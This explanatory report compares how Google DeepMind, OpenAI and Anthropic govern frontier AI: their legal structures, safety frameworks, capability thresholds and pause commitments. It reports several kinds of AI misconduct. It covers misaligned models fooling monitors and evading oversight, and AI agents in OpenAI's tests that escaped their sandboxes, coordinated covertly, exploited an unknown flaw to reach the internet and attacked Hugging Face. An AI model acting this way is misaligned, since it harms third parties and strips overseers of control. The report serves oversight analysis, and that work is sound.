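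Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021. Its position is understandable, since it would have kept paying for technology it no longer controlled. The founders had wanted a check on Google, but according to Singh, an ethics board staffed mostly with Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined laboratory. The laboratory's leaders gained informal influence, because Google had no other team of that size to turn to. But Google also had much more reason to overrule them, because a refusal by DeepMind would now have delayed Gemini, which Google was building into its search engine, phones and cloud services, rather than just ending a research project.

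Hassabis gave up day-to-day control in August 2026 and became the laboratory's chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously its chief technology officer, now runs it and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. In a memo to staff quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Hassabis wrote that he felt AGI was "close at hand". If he is right, he left the post at about the time the 2014 agreement was meant to start mattering. In *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis*, Nolan (2026) reports that several engineers feared the end of the laboratory's long-standing separation from its parent. Google disputes this and says DeepMind keeps its autonomy in research.

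A dispute over military work gives some idea of how much influence staff have. Alex Turner, a core contributor to the laboratory's 2025 safety paper, opposed a Pentagon AI contract from inside the company and left after Google signed it. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he writes that senior managers had insisted Google would not give way. This is one participant's account, and it concerns a contract rather than a model release, but objections from safety staff did not stop the company from signing.

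### The 2025 technical plan

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes how the laboratory hopes to prevent AGI from severely harming humanity. Its thirty authors include Legg. The paper concerns systems that match the top 1 percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and presents a research agenda rather than a finished solution.

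The plan makes five assumptions:

- Developers will keep building AI much as they do now, by training neural networks with more compute and data.
- AI abilities will not level off at the human level.
- Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, but 2030 is plausible.
- AI systems may take over parts of AI research and so speed it up.
- Abilities will grow without large jumps, relative to the compute and effort that go into them.

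The plan depends heavily on the last assumption. If abilities grow in small steps, developers can test their safeguards on each generation of models and repair them before the next. But Shah and colleagues assume small steps per unit of effort, not per year. If automated research compressed five years of progress into one, each step would be as small as before, but developers would have a fifth of the time to respond to it.

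Shah and colleagues sort the dangers into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. An AI system that runs a power grid could cause a blackout in any of these ways. A saboteur might instruct it to cause one (misuse), or it might knowingly cause one against its developers' wishes (misalignment). It might overload a line without knowing that the line needed repair (a mistake). Or several such systems might each behave sensibly but together cause a blackout (a structural risk). The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment because ordinary safety engineering can deal with many mistakes, and structural risks call for rules and institutions that no single developer can supply.

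To prevent misuse, Google DeepMind plans to identify a model's dangerous abilities and keep them from people who would abuse them, through the usual safeguards on weights, access and use.

Google DeepMind proposes two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train an aligned model, which requires good feedback. Because good feedback is hard to give when a model's work is too complicated for people to judge, the company proposes amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people check AI systems. In one version, called debate, two copies of a model argue over an answer and try to expose flaws in each other's arguments, and a person judges. Developers would also search for situations in which the model behaves badly and train it on those.

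The second line is designed to work even if the first fails. Google would treat the model like an employee it doesn't fully trust, limiting its permissions, monitoring its actions and sending suspicious ones to a person. Interpretability research, the attempt to read a network's reasoning from its internal workings, could strengthen both lines.

Two defences are much better than one if they fail independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training produces a misaligned model 1 time in 10 and monitoring misses 1 in 20 serious attempts at harm. The chance that both fail is 1 in 200. But flawed training might produce a model that has learned to fool monitors. If monitoring missed half of that model's attempts, the chance that both fail would rise to 1 in 20.

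The plan is most developed for misuse and for fairly weak misaligned models, and least developed for the superhuman systems that its second assumption allows for. Developers already use refusal training, access controls, account monitoring and tests for dangerous abilities, though none of these is reliable against a determined attacker. Monitoring a model's written reasoning also works to a degree, as long as the model keeps reasoning in text that people can follow and that reflects what it is doing. Amplified oversight is less mature. In experiments, debate has helped weaker judges on some kinds of questions but not others, and nobody has shown that it works for systems well beyond human ability. Interpretability can't yet establish that a model has no hidden aims.

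### What the Frontier Safety Framework requires

The framework turns part of this plan into company procedure. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced the first version days before the Seoul summit. The April 2026 version (Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026) has two tiers of capability threshold. A critical capability level marks an ability that could lead to severe harm without safeguards, while a tracked capability level, new in this version, marks a lower ability that could lead to "significant" harm.

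| Threshold | What the model can do | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons, tracked | Help people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack with significant harm | Whatever Google judges adequate |
| Weapons, critical | Give such people enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Cyberattack, critical | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
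| Manipulation, critical (exploratory) | Systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | Level 2+ |
| Stealth and situational awareness, tracked | Understand its own circumstances and evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out a serious loss of human control | Whatever Google judges adequate |
| AI research acceleration, critical | Has substantially sped up AI progress compared with historical rates | Level 3 |
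| AI research automation, critical | Do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Level 4 |

The security levels come from RAND's five-level scale, in which each level should withstand stronger attackers than the one below. Google added Level 2+, which has extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals.

Google tests a new frontier model against these thresholds before its first external release. It retests later versions if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier conclusion. It also sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels, so that a model doesn't cross a critical level unnoticed between tests. Crossing an alert threshold leads to a response plan. Once a model reaches a critical level, staff must develop safeguards, try to break them and write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk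 is acceptable. Google releases the model only after an internal body accepts that argument.

The safeguards against misuse apply only to releases outside Google. The safeguards for AI research and misalignment also cover high-risk uses inside the company, such as letting a model automate AI research or build security systems.

### How the wording on pausing changed

In the 2024 version, DeepMind wrote that it would put further deployment or development on hold, or adopt additional protocols such as more precise tests, if a model reached a test threshold before its safeguards were ready. In the February 2025 version, a response plan "may" involve putting deployment or development on hold. The April 2026 version has no such sentence.

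Google's safety framework still requires approval before release. In principle, Google also isn't supposed to treat further development as acceptable if a model reaches a critical level and its weights are poorly protected. But Google can accept security below the recommended level if it judges that security adequate, for example because it matches what other companies apply to similar models. Two developers with that rule could each cite the other's weak security as a reason not to stop.

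### Accepted risk, evidence and authority

Google's framework calls for an "acceptable level" of risk, in proportion to the danger and balanced against innovation, but Google gives no number for it. A GovAI researcher's review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the tracked levels and the stronger security but points out that Google never explains how significant harm differs from severe harm. That distinction is almost the only difference between the two weapons thresholds.

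The evidence that a model has crossed a threshold comes from tests designed around particular threats and from expert judgement, but the framework sets no passing or failing scores. The reviewer finds the stealth threshold especially vague, with no indication of which tests would settle whether a model has crossed it. In 2025, however, Google DeepMind's researchers published sixteen candidate tests of stealth and situational awareness. They argued that a model that failed these tests almost certainly couldn't cause severe harm by scheming against its developers, though this argument no longer applies once models begin to pass.

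A different problem with the acceleration threshold is that a model reaches it only after speeding up AI progress. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant acceleration of the AI research process as a whole, though models are automating some parts of it with people still involved. If progress speeds up, staff will have to strengthen security while rivals, and perhaps thieves, are also moving faster.

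The framework doesn't identify who can stop a project, referring only to "the appropriate governance function." The February 2025 version named three internal bodies as examples of those that would approve response plans: DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. The 2026 version adds a governance section that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with procedures for escalation. The GovAI reviewer objects that this section leaves out who can block a deployment and what happens when teams disagree.

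In August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google would move an AI responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into the part of the company that handles lobbying and public policy. Some employees worried that the team would lose independence and find it harder to spot dangers in new models.

Google openly takes competition into account in its framework. It recommends level 4 security for a model that can automate its research teams, but adds that the whole field must adopt it. It also counts the weak safeguards on rivals' models as a reason that releasing its own may add little risk. Hassabis has sought a remedy outside the company by proposing an AI standards body, as Deutscher (2026) reported in July in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*. Without such an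 arrangement, the framework gives Google several grounds for moving at the pace of less careful developers.

### Whether Google can be trusted to hold back a model

Google can withstand delays because it has profits from its other businesses and, as Nolan notes, distribution that its younger rivals can't match. Gemini 3.5 Pro missed three release dates in 2026 without endangering the company, while OpenAI would have found a similar delay much harder to finance. Some Google employees blamed low morale for the delays, and nobody has suggested that safety caused them.

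Legg was writing about the dangers of superintelligence before he co-founded DeepMind. Few companies have published a technical safety plan as thorough as DeepMind's 2025 paper. The report on Gemini 4 Argon covers outside testing, deliberate underperformance in tests, and safeguards designed for a misaligned model. Critics can find gaps in Google's plan largely because Google has published so much of it.

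Google has not always published safety information promptly. In April, Fortune (2025) found that Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available without a model card, the document that summarises a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google had promised at Seoul to disclose this kind of information. A spokesperson said the company had tested the model before release, and the card appeared later that month, when people were already using the model.

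Google's wealth and expertise make it easier to hold back a dangerous model, but they don't require it to. The executives who would have to accept a delay are also responsible for Gemini's success, and in August 2026 they were under pressure to catch up. Pichai told staff that Google had to "accelerate all this work", and Kavukcuoglu wrote of the need for "velocity". No identified body has the power to stop them. The 2014 ethics board was supposed to have that power over AGI, and the framework creates nothing comparable.

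As the framework stands, the executives who want to release a model could be the appropriate governance function. If the framework named a council and executives overruled it, an employee could report a definite breach of the framework, which California's law obliges Google to follow. Naming a council would not solve the problem alone, because Google could still overrule or abolish it.

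## OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. It is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. As its need for money grew, it gave investors a larger role and replaced some of its early promises with weaker ones.

### What each change of legal form gave up

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever and several others founded OpenAI to develop AI for the good of humanity. It had no shareholders, so nobody could demand a return on its research. Musk put in $38 million in the first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

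In 2018 OpenAI published its principles in a Charter, which includes the line "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." OpenAI also made the unusual promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. It wanted to avoid a final race in which nobody had time for precautions. OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

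OpenAI alone judges whether a rival is close enough and careful enough. A rival's stated good intentions can't settle the question, because *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) points out that the leading AI companies all claim to benefit humanity. The Charter is still on OpenAI's website, but Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and campaigners who track OpenAI's commitments, found little public indication of how the company now regards this promise. The group adds that Altman expects OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of 2026, so the promise may soon matter.

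By 2019 OpenAI wanted more compute than donors would pay for. It set up a for-profit company under the non-profit's control and let outsiders invest in it for a capped return. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and the non-profit would get the rest. If a $10 million investment earned $5 billion, for example, the investor would receive $1 billion and the non-profit $4 billion. OpenAI now depended on investors, but the board's duty was still to the mission, and the non-profit would collect much of the money if AGI proved enormously valuable.

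On 17 November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to the staff, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept. Altman returned within five days. Fortune (2024) reports that three directors who had focused on AGI safety lost their seats. The board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but it couldn't make the staff or the investors stay, and without them it would have controlled very little.

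OpenAI removed the profit cap in October 2025, when it turned the for-profit company into a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 concessions. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received shares in place of its claim on profits above the cap. Those shares and its rights to more were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

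The Foundation can spend this money sooner than it could have spent profits above the cap, and it gains even if OpenAI is only moderately successful. In exchange, it gave up much of its claim on the extreme profits that OpenAI had designed the cap for. The investor in the example above would now keep all $5 billion.

### Who controls the company now

The Foundation owns 26 percent of the company and Microsoft owns 27 percent, but only the Foundation appoints the board (Pritchard, 2026, *Who Owns ChatGPT?*). It holds a special class of shares that lets it appoint and remove directors.

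Under the concessions, the directors may consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security, though on most other matters they weigh it against shareholders' interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also require the company to reduce a risk and can halt the release of a model. Google DeepMind's founders spent years seeking a similar check on Google.

Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested delays to models twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said nobody had pushed back. OpenAI hasn't disclosed which models the committee delayed, or why.

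The committee's independence is harder to establish. The boards of the Foundation and the company have almost the same members, who must protect the mission in one role and look after investors in the other. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical assessment, reports that only two of the Foundation's 11 directors, Kolter and Paul Christiano, are not also company directors. Christiano, an alignment researcher, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second such director. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are all part-time, has any staff of its own. Without staff, a part-time committee has to rely on the company for most of its information.

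Musk tried to undo OpenAI's restructuring in court. He sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had enriched themselves at the expense of a charity. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury unanimously found that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed his claims the same day. The jury found that Musk had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026), and the law gave him at most three years to sue. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose. Musk said he would appeal, Free Press Journal reported.

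### The Superalignment pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike. The company gave the team four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, partly by having AI do the research. OpenAI pledged the team 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then.

Few safety promises contain a number. This one did, but it was still hard to check because OpenAI did not publish how much compute it had or when the team would receive its share. The pledge also covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had in 2023, and none of what it acquired later. OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 2.8-fold between 2024 and 2025. If its total compute had grown at that rate from 2023, the pledged amount would have fallen to about 7 percent of the total after one year (0.20 ÷ 2.8) and less than 3 percent after two.

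Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that its compute had never come close to the promised level and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, resigned that month. Leike also resigned, and The Next Web quotes him as writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year into its four-year programme and said it would spread the work across its other research groups.

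There is a reasonable case for spreading the work out, because alignment researchers who work beside the people training a model may influence it more than a separate team can. But the work then no longer has a budget that anyone can compare with the promise.

OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader resigned, and its Mission Alignment team, which had existed for 16 months, in February 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that nearly half of the staff working on the long-term dangers of AGI had left. Two years later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this, saying the leaders for each type of risk all reported to its head of safety.

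### How the Preparedness Framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the safety rules that this team applied. Version 2 dates from April 2025, and OpenAI had not replaced it by September 2026.

The framework covers severe harm, by which OpenAI means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing economic damage that runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. California's legal definition of catastrophic risk starts at just over 50 people or $1 billion. A cyberattack could therefore be catastrophic under California law but much too small for the framework, in which case OpenAI relies on its other safety rules.

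OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability and sets two thresholds for each:

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives meaningful help to someone with basic technical training in making a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
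| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer, compared with 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

At the High level, OpenAI must protect the model's weights, and for biological and cyber abilities it must also have safeguards against misuse before release. At the Critical level, it must have safeguards during development too. OpenAI had not specified those safeguards when it wrote the framework, so it promised to halt further development of any Critical model until it had.

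The second test for Critical self-improvement triggers late, like Google's threshold for research acceleration. OpenAI calls it a lagging indicator, because research must have run at five times its 2024 speed for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI would have made 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before the test required it to stop. The other test, for a superhuman research scientist, could give an earlier warning, but it is harder to define.

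OpenAI also watches several abilities that it considers too poorly understood to set thresholds for, including deliberately underperforming in tests and undermining a model's safeguards. In version 2 of the framework, it moved nuclear and radiological weapons to this group and dropped persuasion, leaving it to other policies.

Before a release, staff run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, so that refusals don't hide what it can do. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can ask for deeper tests. If a model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on the safeguards and the remaining risk.

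For a model that might itself behave harmfully, OpenAI can argue that the model can't act on its own, that it reliably follows human values or instructions, that monitors would catch it, or that it has no access to anything it could damage. Safeguards against this kind of harm are less widely required than those against misuse. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that only the cybersecurity thresholds trigger them directly. At the High level, a model that greatly speeds up AI research needs only better security, even though a misaligned model in that role could influence its successors.

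The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he names, who makes the decision. He can accept whatever risk remains, reject the group's advice, or act without consulting it. He also appoints the group's members to one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse his decision. OpenAI's framework is clearer about who is responsible than Google's, which leaves the decision to an unnamed "governance function". But it gives the internal advisers no independence from the person they advise, so the board committee is the only real check on him.

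OpenAI also does not state what probability of severe harm would lead it to hold a model back. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which leaves the chief executive to decide what is sufficient.

The framework also allows OpenAI to change its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this, find that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

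Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's filters block 99 percent of requests for help with a weapon and a rival's equally capable model blocks 50 percent. OpenAI could argue that criminals will use the rival's model, lower its standard to 60 percent, and still be the more careful of the two. A third company with a similar clause could then lower its standard to 55 percent. Public announcements would at least let outsiders see the standards falling.

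This reasoning applies much better to misuse than to loss of control, because a rival's badly controlled model doesn't make OpenAI's own model less likely to escape. The clause covers all three kinds of ability without making this distinction.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's law and the EU's code. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included practices that went beyond the law. Not For Private Gain objects that the new document lacks several of the Preparedness Framework's promises, including the halt at the Critical level. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the new document, so the firmest pause commitment, which is in the Preparedness Framework, is harder to enforce.

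### Astra and the pause of August 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to apply these rules to a model that might be Critical. The company had just lost control of some of its AI agents during cybersecurity tests. The agents were supposed to work separately in closed computing environments called sandboxes, but from May they communicated through an improvised message board. In July they used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They stole Hugging Face's internal credentials and copied private code.

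OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. On 27 June, its staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. The monitors that read a model's written reasoning were not running on these tests. Not For Private Gain adds that OpenAI took a week to realise its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Two of the claims that the framework allows failed in this case: that monitors would catch a harmful model, and that its environment would contain it.

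On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that around that time the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also isolated risky work from the internet more strictly and extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its strongest models used tools. If a monitor detects a probable breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they should pause the work.

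OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the activity being monitored. The Superalignment pledge was also for 20 percent, but of a different total. This time, providing the compute was a condition of continuing the work, which made it harder to put off.

The largest run resumed on 28 August, according to Not For Private Gain. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra the company's first Critical model and described stronger safeguards for its release. The company has since released the model.

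Whether OpenAI kept its word depends on how one interprets its commitment. The company did slow down, which was a considerable sacrifice while it was preparing to list its shares and its rivals kept working. Few safety frameworks have had such a visible effect. But some work on Astra continued under tighter security. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, yet it promised that update only in August, after Astra had probably reached the threshold. OpenAI therefore decided what counted as adequate protection for a Critical model while that model was waiting for release, when the pressure to accept weaker protection is greatest.

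### The June 2026 plan

Two months before the pause, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's broader plan, *Built for broad benefit* (2026). Its goals are to build an automated AI researcher, speed up the economy while sharing the gains widely, and give everyone on Earth a personal AGI.

They expect that by March 2028 AI systems working with OpenAI's staff may do a significant fraction of its research. They consider this necessary for safety because alignment is a hard research problem that people will need AI's help to solve. But they reject automating everything, which they call unfulfilling and dangerous. The Decoder interprets this as a shift away from full automation and leaves open whether the reasons are technical or social.

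The other part of Altman and Pachocki's safety argument is about institutions. They believe spreading power widely is safer than concentrating it, and that society can adapt to AI as it adapted to cars, with the equivalent of seat belts and traffic laws. They want an international organisation that could coordinate the leading developers and slow frontier development when safety research falls behind.

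The plan is much less definite about how OpenAI would know whether it was working. It doesn't define a "significant fraction" of research, or describe the evidence OpenAI would need before giving AI systems a larger share. It sets no capability thresholds, and it doesn't say what OpenAI would do if governments never create the international organisation. The third goal, a personal AGI for everyone, would also give one to people who want to build weapons, and the plan doesn't explain how OpenAI would keep dangerous abilities from them.

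The plan is also in tension with the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI gets far enough with the plan's first goal, an automated researcher, the model will reach the framework's Critical threshold for self-improvement, and the company will have to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Altman and Pachocki do not mention this.

Other statements from the same year add little detail on this. In April, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) said OpenAI expected periods when it would have to solve serious safety problems with governments and other AGI projects before continuing, but it did not repeat the Charter's promise to stop competing. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, went further and called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence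 to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they want developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. They offered this as a starting point for standards that all the leading laboratories would share.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it later identified as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In its first statement, OpenAI accused them of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The company did not say what the information was or who had received it.

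The researchers responded with an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said OpenAI had told him it dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to ensure advanced models can be monitored. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

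According to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies, and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust.

Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company with valuable secrets needs such rules. Without knowing what the researchers shared, outsiders can't tell whether the breach was serious or whether OpenAI would have punished it as severely in another department.

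The three researchers warned that the way OpenAI had spoken about their dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement. The effect on other employees doesn't depend on who was right. Outside evaluators learn much of what they know from staff, and an employee who isn't sure what she may tell them now has a strong reason to say less. The researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

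Later that month an outside review found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents. In response, OpenAI said in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. In November it published a fuller account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model internally, and further protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

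## Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Policy

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several of their colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. In September 2023 it became the first AI company to publish a safety framework, which it calls the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic promised to stop training or releasing models if its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. It dropped that promise in February 2026, but nine months later it delayed a training run anyway.

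### Why a safety-minded company builds frontier models

Anthropic calls its strategy a calculated bet. The company reasons that if powerful AI is coming whether or not Anthropic builds it, developers who care about safety should be at the frontier rather than leave it to those who care less. At the frontier, they can study the most capable models and influence rivals and lawmakers.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how developers train and test their models and whether they hold one back when something looks wrong, so it isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. A careful company can therefore lower the risk from its own models, and he believes its example also lowers the risk from other companies' models, an effect he calls a "race to the top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice,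 Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

The obvious objection is that even a careful developer adds risk and competition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four developers each run an independent 2 percent risk of causing a catastrophe in a given year. Together they run a risk of about 7.8 percent (1 − 0.98⁴). A fifth developer that is twice as careful, at 1 percent, raises the total to about 8.7 percent. To cancel out the risk it adds, it must persuade each of the other four to cut theirs by about an eighth, to 1.75 percent. If its arrival also makes the others hurry, it must persuade them to cut more.

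Amodei admits the tension. His strategy works best for the leading company, but he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field."

Anthropic (2026), reviewing its policy's first two and a half years, notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. California, New York and the European Union later began requiring such documents by law. This fits Amodei's theory, but METR was promoting the same idea and governments were asking for frameworks at summits, so rivals might have published them without Anthropic's example. It is also easier for rivals to publish a similar framework than to show similar restraint. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with the company in 2026. Some argued that it had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, in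 which AI systems build their own more capable successors.

### The trust and the directors

Like OpenAI, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose is to develop AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The law rarely forces directors to put that purpose ahead of profit, because only shareholders can sue over how directors balance the two.

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust to give people other than investors a say in its governance. As the company described it in 2023, the trust has five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, who choose their own successors. The trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them appoint and remove one of five directors at first and eventually a majority. Other shareholders elect the rest. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

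The trust's power over a particular model is mostly indirect. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the version in force in early December, the chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the trust. The trust can demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, it cannot halt a release. Trustees who objected strongly enough would have to replace directors, which would be slow. The board must consult the trust before changing the policy but does not need its approval.

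Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, raising more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86*, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The day before, the center had published a statement criticising the company's risk-taking, and more than 1,000 people have signed it. The money makes it easier for Anthropic to afford a delay, but its many new shareholders may be less willing to accept one.

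### The original promise and its escape clause

Anthropic modelled its first policy on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous organisms. Each AI Safety Level, or ASL, was a set of safeguards for models above a certain level of ability. For instance, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to apply the ASL-3 protections against misuse and theft. The company described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, expecting to specify them as it learned more.

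The levels had force because Anthropic committed to pause training and release if a model was about to reach a level whose safeguards weren't ready. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, quotes the company describing its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

A footnote provided an exception to the promise. In version 1.0 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help with the defence. Version 2.0 extended the exception to ordinary competition. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, but it would also have to press the US government to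 regulate. Many readers continued to treat the promise as firm.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Introduced safety levels and the pause commitment |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Replaced fixed tests with broader arguments about a model's abilities; widened the escape clause |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Split the AI research threshold in two; added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
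| 2.2 | May 2025 | Dropped sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Rewrote the whole policy and removed the pause commitment |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarified the AI research threshold and Anthropic's freedom to pause if it chooses |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Let the trust demand outside reviews and approve reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
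| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revised the AI research threshold again; limited who must see unredacted risk reports |

Some changes made the policy easier to follow. In 2024 Anthropic found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that other tests had omitted some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal. Version 2.0 then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six because, Anthropic argued, the shorter interval had forced teams to rush. Version 2.2 relaxed the security standard in the same month that Anthropic first applied it to a model. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that the few employees able to steal one would add little to that threat.

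The policy also prompted work that a looser one might not have. To meet its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had them running by May 2025 at what it considered a reasonable cost.

### What version 3.0 changed

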